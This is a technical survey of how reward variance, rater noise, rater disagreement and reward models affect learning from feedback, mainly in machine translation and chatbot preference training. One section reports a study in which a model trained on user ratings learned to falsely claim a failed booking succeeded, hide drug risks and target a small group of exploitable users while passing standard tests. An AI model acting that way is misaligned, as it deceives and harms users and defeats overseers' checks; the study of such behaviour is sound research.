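A score can rank all outputs correctly and still be nearly useless for training if the outputs the policy is likely to produce get nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure how much these scores differ by their variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected score by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Random rater error also spreads out the observed scores, but this doesn't help training because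 it doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones.

Suppose raters score three outputs in the correct order, giving A 0.400, B 0.401 and C zero. Once the learner stops producing C, the gradient depends on the difference between A and B. That difference is 0.001 instead of the true 0.3, so the gradient is 300 times smaller than it should be. A learning rate 300 times higher would compensate at that stage, but it would make the updates far too large earlier, while C is still common.

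Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to supply the target score. They built a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11 by shrinking the gaps between target scores without changing their order. Training on this reward raised the target score much more slowly than training on a reward model that had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly. For the first few passes through the data, a reward model could work better than the target score itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the gains from reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

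*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors speed up learning. The gradient on each output's logit is scaled by that output's probability, so a likely but mediocre output can gain more probability than an excellent but rare one. In the paper's experiment, the best output scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre output starts at 20% and the best at 1%, the average score is −0.62, and the gradient is 0.28 on the mediocre output's logit and 0.016 on the best output's.

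The policy then concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there. If the raters wrongly give that output −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the outputs have nothing in common. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, as "heavy storm" resembles "heavy thunderstorm", learning the first may help with the second, and the policy may not stall at all.

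They also identify errors that do little harm:

- **An overrated output that still scores below average.** If raters give C 0.45 instead of 0.1, they wrongly place it above A. But the expected observed score is 0.495, so the learner still makes C less likely and B is still the best choice.
- **A wrong score for a very unlikely output.** The learner rarely encounters the error. This protection is temporary, because the probability at which the proof still applies shrinks exponentially with the length of training. If the overrated output has the highest observed score of all, enough training can still find it.

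The proofs cover a simple policy with one input and exact gradients, but an experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model showed a similar effect. A response counted as correct only if it met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. Shang and colleagues compared giving half a point for each constraint with giving a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both methods usually worked. In some other cases, half points taught both constraints and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

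The effect of an error thus depends on the starting policy as well as the score, which makes a reward model hard to judge in advance. Shang and colleagues modified the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors among outputs that score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the new measure usually predicted the gain in target score better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Until better tests exist, the safest check is to collect some target scores for the system's current outputs during training and stop when those scores begin to fall.

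## Simulated raters: how much distortion learning withstands

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of rater error: coarse scoring, inconsistency, and harshness or leniency. They trained translation systems with their actor-critic algorithm, first on exact scores and then on scores distorted to imitate each kind of error. Because they still had the exact scores, they could measure how much each distortion reduced the improvement.

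### Data and measures

The systems translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English. After supervised training on 186,000 German or 190,000 Chinese sentences with reference translations, each system made one pass through a bandit set of about 165,000 sentences, receiving one score per translation. The systems had already seen over 95% of the bandit sentences during supervised training, so the bandit pass mostly tests whether scores can improve the translation of familiar sentences.

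The paper reports two measures, both on the 0 to 100 scale and averaged over five runs:

- Sentence BLEU is the target score. It is the average smoothed BLEU of the translations that the system sampled during the pass.
- Held-out BLEU covers 9,100 German or 7,400 Chinese test sentences outside the training data. It pools the word-sequence counts of the whole test set, and the system picks the most likely word at every step instead of sampling.

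### Three distortions

"Heavy storm over the capital", which scores 0.53 under the paper's version of BLEU, can illustrate all three distortions.

The coarse rater rounds the exact score r, so the learner receives s = round(g·r)/g, which has g + 1 possible values. With g = 5, the steps are 0.2 wide and 0.53 becomes 0.6. With g = 1, every score is either 0 or 1, and 0.53 becomes 1.

To model the inconsistent rater, Nguyen and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translated sentences, each rated several times. They treated each sentence's average rating as its true quality and measured how much individual ratings differed from it. In their model, s comes from a normal distribution with mean r and variance λσ(r)². On the 0 to 100 scale, σ(r) is 0.64r − 0.02 for scores below 50 and 67 − 0.67r for the rest, so raters disagree most about middling translations. The storm sentence has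 a σ of 31.5, so about a third of its ratings would fall below 21 or above 85. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the crowd workers' variance, and the experiments covered values from 0.1 to 5.

As written, this formula can produce ratings outside the scale, and would do so about 11% of the time for the storm sentence. Capping the ratings, as a real scale does, would shift the average slightly.

Harsh and lenient raters follow s = r^ρ. A harsh rater with ρ = 4 gives the storm sentence 0.08, and a lenient one with ρ = 0.25 gives it 0.85.

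### Gains with exact scores

The table compares one pass of learning from exact scores with one pass of supervised training on the same sentences. Before this comparison, the fully trained systems had made ten passes through the supervised data, and the weakly trained ones had made one.

| Starting system | Measure | Start | Gain from references | Gain from scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German, fully trained | Sentence BLEU | 38.26 | +0.07 | +2.82 |
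| | Held-out BLEU | 24.94 | +1.48 | +1.82 |
| Chinese, fully trained | Sentence BLEU | 32.79 | +0.36 | +1.08 |
| | Held-out BLEU | 13.73 | +1.18 | +0.86 |
| German, weakly trained | Sentence BLEU | 19.15 | +2.94 | +7.07 |
| | Held-out BLEU | 19.63 | +3.94 | +1.61 |
| Chinese, weakly trained | Sentence BLEU | 14.77 | +1.11 | +3.60 |
| | Held-out BLEU | 9.34 | +2.31 | +0.92 |

For the fully trained German system, training on one score per sentence worked slightly better than training on one reference per sentence, even when tested on new text. The system had already trained on nearly all of the references ten times, so an eleventh pass probably added little. That would explain why the result differs from the 2017 adaptation experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, which found a rate of about 19 scores per reference for a system learning a new subject.

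With five passes instead of one, the gains in sentence BLEU grew to 6.73 for German and 4.56 for Chinese. Users would have had to rate a new translation of every sentence on each pass.

### Gains with distorted scores

Coarse scores did little harm. With six or more possible scores, the systems gained as much sentence BLEU as they did with exact scores. With fewer, the gain shrank steadily, though Nguyen and colleagues report that it was still at least one point when every score was 0 or 1. A one-point gain would be about a third of what exact scores achieved for German, and nearly all of the 1.08 points they achieved for Chinese.

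Noise was the most harmful of the three distortions. The systems tolerated about 20% of the human variance, which is 45% of the typical human error, without any loss. With noise at the full human level, the gain fell by about 30%, to roughly 2.0 points for German and 0.8 for Chinese. The gain fell quickly with still more noise, but the systems continued to improve on their starting point.

The systems could learn from such noisy ratings because much of the error cancels across many sentences. A German translation with a true score of 38 gets ratings with a standard deviation of about 24 points, nearly nine times the whole gain from exact scores, but each update combines 64 sentences and one pass contains about 2,600 updates. Noise that averages to zero also leaves the objective unchanged, so the missing 30% is probably due to slower learning, which more ratings could make up for. The paper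 doesn't test this, since its distorted runs last for a single pass.

With most of the skewed raters, the systems kept at least 90% of their gain. Lenient raters had no effect on the Chinese gain and reduced the German gain by 7%. The harshest rater, with ρ = 4, was the exception and reduced the Chinese gain by 35%. This rater turns scores of 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.008 and 0.026, which shrinks the difference between them from 0.1 to less than 0.02, while the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 grows to about 0.25. The learner then gets most of its information from translations that are already good, and the Chinese system produced fewer of those.

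Two details of the training may also have affected these results. The systems used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by its recent typical size, so a rater who gives lower scores throughout has less effect than under the basic policy gradient. The critic had learned from undistorted scores before the bandit pass, which probably helped against noise but hurt with harsh raters. Until the critic adapted, it predicted much higher scores than these raters gave, and a poor baseline makes updates noisier.

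According to the paper's introduction, the results under realistic settings "do not significantly degrade from a noise-free setting". This is fair for six-point scales and moderate skew, but not for the measured level of human noise, which caused a 30% loss. The experiments also applied the distortions one at a time, whereas real star ratings are coarse, inconsistent and possibly harsh all at once.

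### Why the two measures disagree

Learning from scores raised the weakly trained German system's sentence BLEU by 7.07, compared with 2.94 for learning from references, but it raised held-out BLEU by only 1.61, compared with 3.94. The paper's text emphasises sentence BLEU and says that scores improved the weakly trained systems over three times as much as references did. That is true for Chinese, where the ratio is 3.2, but not for German, where it is 2.4.

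Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of the references, which supervised training maximises, tracks held-out BLEU more closely than sentence BLEU does. Sentence BLEU counts a five-word sentence as much as a 20-word one, while held-out BLEU pools word sequences from all sentences, so longer sentences count for more. Smoothing also favours short sentences. If no four-word sequences match, adding one to the counts gives a five-word translation a matching fraction of 1/3 and a 20-word translation 1/18. A system could therefore raise its average sentence BLEU mainly through short sentences, with little effect on held-out BLEU.

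A more important difference is probably that sentence BLEU is measured on sampled translations, while held-out BLEU is measured on the most likely words. Sampling sometimes picks a poor word even when the system's first choice is right. If training makes the first choice more probable, sampled translations improve but the most likely translation stays the same. The policy gradient sharpens the distribution in this way. Choshen and colleagues found that it reduced the average entropy of their system's word choices, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, from 3.45 to 2.82. Supervised training should sharpen the distribution less, because if references translate a phrase in three ways, the best fit spreads probability over all three. In the later TED experiment by Kiegeland and Kreutzer, training on scores sharpened the distribution much more than training on references did.

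Sharpening would also explain why references had little effect on the fully trained German system's sentence BLEU. They added 1.48 points on new text, so the system learned something from them, but its samples improved by only 0.07. A weakly trained system spreads its probability more widely, so it has more to gain from sharpening. Scoring sampled translations of the test sentences would show how much of the 7.07 came from sharpening.

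Repeated training on the same sentences also raises sentence BLEU much more than it improves translation of new text. Between the first and tenth passes of supervised training, the German system's sentence BLEU doubled from 19.15 to 38.26, while held-out BLEU rose by only 5.31. Familiarity with the sentences is a less likely explanation for the gains from a single pass of scores, because the learner did not see the references again and had to translate each sentence before receiving its score. Over five passes, however, it could have learned which wordings had scored well for particular sentences.

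Even the held-out gains may be larger than a deployed system would achieve. Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and chooses the best complete one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested a system with and without beam search that, like these, had already trained on TED talks. The policy gradient with a running average gained 0.71 BLEU when the system picked the most likely word at each step, but only 0.28 when it used beam search with five candidates. Beam search had already found some of the better translations without any feedback. When the system had to adapt from general text to TED talks, the gains were 4.57 and 4.18, so beam search replaced a much smaller share of the gain from feedback.

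### What the simulation leaves out

None of the three distortions reverses the order of two outputs on average, so the experiment provides no evidence about raters who prefer fluent mistranslations to clumsy but correct translations.

This omission matters more for current training methods. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for translation, points out that group-relative training depends on ranking the candidates correctly, so a rater who reverses their order can push the system toward worse outputs. A harsh rater would probably do less damage than in 2017, because group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels much of the effect of a rater using only a narrow part of the scale.

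The simulated errors are also independent once the true score is fixed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the input. A rater who dislikes technical vocabulary, for example, would rate every medical sentence lower, and collecting more ratings from the same person wouldn't cancel the error. Finally, the simulated raters apply the same formula from the first translation to the last, whatever the system has learned to do in the meantime.

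### When errors concentrate on close calls

Later simulations used preferences between two language model responses instead of translation scores. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) replaces human annotators with prompted language models and reverses a quarter of their choices at random. It tested reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and over-optimisation first appeared at 25%. Random reversals contributed more to over-optimisation than differences between the simulated annotators did.

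Reversing a quarter of the choices at random only halves the average preference for the better response and does not change which one wins. This result can still occur because the noise is in a fixed set of labels used to train a reward model, which can learn some of the accidental errors. The same errors then affect the language model's reward every time it produces a similar response. In the 2017 experiment, each translation got a new error, so the errors could cancel.

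*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled. The experiment used two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses. Wu swapped the labels of 30% of the pairs, choosing either the clearest preferences or the closest calls. For the smaller model, swapping the clearest ones reversed 23% of the reward model's preferences. Swapping the closest calls reversed 40%, almost as many as the 44% reversed by swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves the labels with no information. One possible reason is that a wrong label on a close call conflicts with fewer similar examples.

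Close calls are also where people probably make the most mistakes, so a simulation with uniform errors may be too optimistic. However, choosing the slightly worse of two responses does little harm, and the count of reversed preferences gives every mistake equal weight. The 40% therefore probably overstates the loss in quality compared with the 23%.

The usual accuracy check was a poor way to detect the damage from wrong labels. When Wu swapped labels at random, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at an error rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Yet with 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. A reward model trained with half the labels swapped tended to give longer responses higher scores, so even its scores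 were not random. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

Wu tested the effect on outputs by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selecting the one each reward model scored highest, and scoring that response with a reward model trained on clean labels. With half the labels swapped, the selected response was no better than a random one, although the corrupted model's score for it kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Because this procedure doesn't train the language model, it can't show whether training would have made the responses worse.

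Some methods try to learn which labels are likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates raters whose probability of reversing a preference label depends on the example. Standard methods that train directly on preference pairs lost accuracy sharply as the reversal rate rose. A version that also estimated each pair's probability of reversal lost less accuracy, and its estimates closely matched the simulated probabilities. Real annotators may not follow a pattern that such a model can learn.

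### When the system can influence its raters

Scoring errors are most dangerous when a policy can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers, concludes that systematic errors act much like random noise if the policy can't exploit them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it could exploit. The ratings came from users played by other language models. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

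In another task, users asked for advice about a harmful action, such as trying a drug. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks. Its output changed the person who would later rate it, which the 2017 formulas can't represent. Williams and colleagues admit that this particular set-up is unrealistic.

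Other experiments varied how many users had exploitable ratings. In simulated therapy conversations, most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority gave positive ratings when the model encouraged habits such as drug use. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged the harmful habits with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

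Sound advice would have earned a higher average rating across all users, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would have learned to give it. But the policy depends on the input, which here revealed who was rating. The model could therefore maximise each group's ratings separately, and ratings from the reliable 98% of users did not correct how it treated the other 2%. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response.

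Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much in the therapy task, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the false claims of success in the booking task, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not detect the targeted behaviour. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original model.

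The simulation shows that a policy can find a small group of exploitable raters, but not how common such raters are. The raters were language models following prompts, and the descriptions of exploitable raters often called them gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy still learned to target these raters when their descriptions left out such labels.

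## What human raters' scores are worth: agreement, and learning a model of the ratings

The simulated raters followed formulas that Nguyen and colleagues chose. Real raters contradict one another and themselves, and this inconsistency has to be measured. In their 2018 reliability study, Kreutzer and colleagues measured both kinds, trained reward models on the ratings and used those models to improve a translation system.

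### The rating experiment

They translated German TED talks into English with two systems, one trained on general text and one also trained on TED talks. They picked 400 pairs of translations from the output that were similar in length but differed as much as possible in quality. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Nobody saw a reference translation, since the users of a real system wouldn't have one. The first group rated 200 of the translations twice, and the second group saw the same 100 pairs twice.

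They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

For five-point ratings, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. It can also be computed when some ratings are missing. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as a threshold for reliable data, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses this threshold to separate questions that people agree on from those they don't.

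Suppose one rater gives three translations scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their scores differ by 1 on every translation, so D_o is 1. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six scores is 2.2, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.2, or 0.55, even though both raters rank the translations in the same order.

The table gives alpha for the student raters, including several filtered versions of the data.

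| Feedback | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five-point ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Five-point, standardised for each rater | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Five-point, standardised, eight most consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Pairwise, five most consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Five-point, standardised, without the most disputed translations | 0.324 | 0.385 |
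| Pairwise, without the most disputed pairs | 0.352 | 0.572 |

Agreement between raters was far below 0.667 in every version. Raters agreed with themselves more often when they compared translations (0.509 versus 0.401), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for comparisons.

For five-point ratings, alpha is roughly the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between translations. After standardising, about 28% of the variation came from differences that the raters agreed on. About 12% was specific to individual raters but repeatable, and the remaining 60% came from raters' inconsistency with themselves. Most of the disagreement was therefore noise that averaging reduces. If errors are independent, the reliability of an average over n raters is nα/(1 + (n − 1)α),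 so with an alpha of 0.282 for a single student's rating, the average of all 16 has a quite high reliability of 0.86.

### Why standardising works

One can model rater j's score as s = a_j·r + b_j + noise, where b_j is the rater's generosity and a_j is how widely the rater spreads scores. Standardising subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by their standard deviation. In the example with three translations, both raters' scores become −1, 0 and 1, and alpha rises from 0.55 to 1.

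A rater's offset and scale affect all of their scores in the same way, so researchers can estimate them without knowing the true quality of any translation. Differences between raters can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

Standardising requires raters to see comparable material. If one student had received only bad translations, subtracting that student's average score would have made those translations look as good as the ones other students rated. Standardising also can't correct errors that depend on the output, such as a preference for fluent mistranslations.

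### Filtering, and what raters found hard

Dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement much more than standardising did, but it made the average rating only slightly more reliable. By the same formula, the average of the eight most consistent raters has a reliability of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for all 16.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change what the ratings measure, because consistent raters may hold different opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise. Part of the effect may arise because someone who rates almost everything near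 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering changes the score that a system would learn to maximise.

Removing disputed translations raises agreement almost by definition, and it may remove the cases where feedback matters most. One of the most disputed translations in the 2018 study was "Find out how you would survive." It is fluent and correct, but the system left out the second sentence of the German original. Raters said the hardest parts of the five-point task were weighing different types of error and judging long sentences with a few serious mistakes.

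In the pairwise task, raters had trouble with translations that were similar or equally bad. One pair differed only in "offered the people something" and "offered people anything". The published average and spread imply that the 14 raters split eight to six on this pair, with none choosing the "no preference" option. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), raters gave the pairwise task 5.7 and the five-point task 4.8.

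### Training a reward model

Kreutzer and colleagues trained their reward models, neural networks that read a source sentence and its translation, in two ways.

For the five-point ratings, they used regression. They standardised each rater's scores, averaged them over raters, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and trained the network to predict these values by minimising the mean squared error.

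For the pairwise choices they used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two predicted scores, r̂₁ and r̂₂, into the probability that a rater prefers the first translation:

P = exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂)).

Training brings P, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first translation, close to Q, the share of raters who did, by minimising −[Q log P + (1 − Q) log(1 − P)]. If ten of 14 raters prefer the first translation, the loss is lowest when the first translation's predicted score exceeds the second's by log(10/4), or about 0.92.

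To keep the networks from memorising such a small dataset, the researchers added 90,000 translations of general text with BLEU scores computed from references. About four in five training batches came from this extra data.

They tested the reward models on 1,314 other translations by computing the rank correlation between the models' scores and translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. Fewer edits are better, so a good reward model has a strongly negative correlation.

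| Labels on the TED translations | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLEU | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| Human feedback | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Human feedback, most consistent raters only | −0.234 | −0.126 |

Regression did better with both human and simulated feedback, so the unreliability of human comparisons can't be the main reason. The regression model had twice as many labelled examples, 800 translations instead of 400 pairs. The simulated preferences were also very weak because they came from putting BLEU scores between 0 and 1 straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. A translation scoring 0.6 has only a 60% probability of being preferred to one scoring 0.2, even though that is a large difference in BLEU. The experiment favours regression for this small dataset, but it doesn't show that a model generally learns more from ratings than from comparisons.

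### What 800 rated translations achieved

The system trained on general text scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Two methods improved it: training directly on the 800 rated translations, and using the policy gradient with scores from a reward model. The second method sampled five translations per sentence and subtracted a running average from the scores.

| Method | BLEU with simulated scores | BLEU with human feedback |
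|---|---:|---:|
| Direct training on 800 rated translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model, Bradley–Terry | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model, regression | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| A reference-based score for every sample | 32.5 | – |

With human ratings, the regression model raised BLEU by 1.1 points, twice the gain from direct training. Keeping only the consistent raters also gave a BLEU score of 28.1, which fits the small improvement in the reliability of the average rating.

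Replacing BLEU labels with human ratings lowered performance by only 0.1 points, while replacing exact scores with a reward model's predictions lowered it by 4.3. The main limit was therefore how well a model could generalise from 800 examples, and rater error in the averaged ratings mattered much less.

The human ratings may not account for the whole gain of 1.1 points. The reward model also learned from 90,000 BLEU-scored translations, and the study doesn't include a reward model trained on those alone. Direct training has a similar problem. Half of the 800 translations came from the system that had already learned from TED references, so making them more likely could help whatever their ratings were. The researchers also evaluated the final systems only with automatic metrics, so they don't know whether the students would have preferred the new translations.

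A reward model supplies unlimited scores and also reduces noise in the ratings. Its expected squared error is lowest when it predicts the average rating, so independent errors tend to cancel across raters and similar translations. Errors that raters share remain, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several that occur in preference data, such as favouring long answers because they look more helpful and preferring fluent but wrong answers.

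A reward model also makes its own errors on outputs unlike its training data. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore kept exploration low, so that the system rarely sampled translations the reward model couldn't score reliably.

### Experts and crowd workers

Having another group judge the same outputs shows whether raters share an error. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark and classify every error in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs. Most sets came from machine translation systems and the rest from humans. The penalty was five points for a major error and usually one for a minor error. Other professionals and crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The study also used the official ratings from a 2020 translation competition, which came from researchers and translators for English–German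 and from crowd workers for Chinese–English.

The table shows how many pairs of translation sets each group put in the same order as the professionals who marked errors. The counts come from the published rankings.

| Raters | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Official competition ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

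Crowd workers ranked the English–German systems in almost the same order as the professionals did. They ranked the Chinese–English systems little better than chance, though most of those systems were close in quality, and the crowd gave one rating per passage while the professionals gave three. The official Chinese–English ratings placed a human translation last of nine, while the professionals placed it above all eight machine systems.

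The crowd's English–German scores spanned 0.46 points on the 0–6 scale, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. A compressed scale only slows learning. More seriously, the crowd misranked a human translation that linguists had reworded to be less literal. Professionals scored it above the best machine system, 4.32 to 3.95, while the crowd scored it slightly below, 5.04 to 5.11. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A system trained on this crowd's scores could learn to translate too literally.

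This problem probably grows as systems improve, because the remaining errors are harder for non-experts to notice. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies that had supported crowd evaluation used older, weaker translation systems.

Even experts agree less about single passages than about whole systems. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically, but the rank correlation between their scores for individual passages was only about 0.5. A bandit learner receives its feedback on individual passages.

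*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts' and crowd workers' judgments of language-model responses, using a dataset in which two people from each group judged every pair of responses. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models identically, but Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that their rankings would have differed with ten models.

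The 9.2% doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. If every rater independently picked the better response 80% of the time, two identical groups would still disagree in about 11% of the cases where each group was unanimous.

### Agreement about language-model responses

Recent studies of language-model responses often find that two people choose the same response in 70% to 80% of pairs. *TaP* (2025) measured nearly 80% on 300 pairs, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43. The corrected agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for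 the arts.

A model trained on these labels can exceed the 71.4% accuracy that the rubric study treats as a practical upper limit, because training on many noisy labels can make a model more consistent than the people who supplied them. If each expert picks the better report with a probability of 0.83, two experts agree about 71% of the time. A model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

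People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made their choices again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This fell to 59% when the original preference was slight, so the researchers tested their models only on clear preferences. The test labels are more reliable as a result, but the tests don't show how well the models predict slight preferences.

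Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They were looking for large inconsistencies, so this example isn't typical. In the same dataset, when one person rated repeated or nearly identical items, 20% of those items received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

### Ratings or comparisons?

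Measurements only modestly support the usual view that comparisons are simpler than absolute scores and produce higher agreement among raters. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) states this view, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that language-model developers commonly train on rankings.

In the aesthetics study, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), grades from 0 to 4 had an alpha of 0.57, while choices between two responses had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42. These coefficients measure different things, so they don't show that grades were more reliable. Averaging several annotators' grades gave a reliability of 0.80, the value the averaging formula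 gives for three people.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. They had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways, then converted every result into a preference between two translations, or a tie, before computing alpha.

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
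|---|---:|---:|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Plain comparisons were barely more reliable than separate judgements, though they cost about a third less than marking errors. Seeing both translations helped most when the translators also marked the errors. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 67.5% of the time if they saw the translations side by side and 27% of the time if they saw them separately. All the alphas are low partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

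Reliability aside, comparisons don't record how much better one output is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons alone. In the earlier example of two writing styles, the formal one wins on business emails and the informal one on chats. Comparisons give each style one win, and only the sizes of the differences show that the formal style is better overall.

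The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people prefer it. But nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model assigns the two improvements similar values.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and divided each labeller's answers by that person's standard deviation. The labellers reported that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. In a small test with 401 cases, training on these amounts selected the labeller's overall preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

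Full chatbot models trained with the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each case by the amount the labeller said they would pay gave 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style. The labellers never had to pay, so the amounts may exaggerate how much they cared, but exaggerating every amount by the same factor would only rescale the feedback.

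## Learning from the logged feedback of deployed systems

In the studies described so far, the scores mostly came from formulas or from raters whom researchers had recruited. A deployed system gets its feedback from users who are busy with other tasks, and it rarely learns from each score as it arrives. The operator shows every user the system's most likely output, logs the input, output and feedback, and later trains a new version on this log.

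Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler explain in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) that learning live would slow down a commercial translation service, and that the company wants to test each new version before customers see it. Exploration would also mean deliberately showing some customers worse translations. Learning from a log instead is called counterfactual or off-policy learning, because the learner has to use the scores an older policy received to work out how a new policy would have performed.

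### Reweighting the log

A log contains too many of the outputs that the old system favoured. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. Let p₀(y|x) be the old system's probability of producing output y, known as the propensity, and let p(y|x) be the new system's. The new system's expected score is

Σ p(y|x) s(x,y) = Σ p₀(y|x) · [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] · s(x,y).

The right-hand side is an average over the old system's outputs, so we can estimate it from the log by multiplying each score by the weight p/p₀ and averaging the results.

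In the running example, the old system draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose a new system would draw them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The weights are 1/3, 7/3 and 1. A log with six As, three Bs and one C gives

(6 × 1/3 × 0.4 + 3 × 7/3 × 0.7 + 1 × 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.58,

which is exactly the new system's expected score, although nobody has run it yet.

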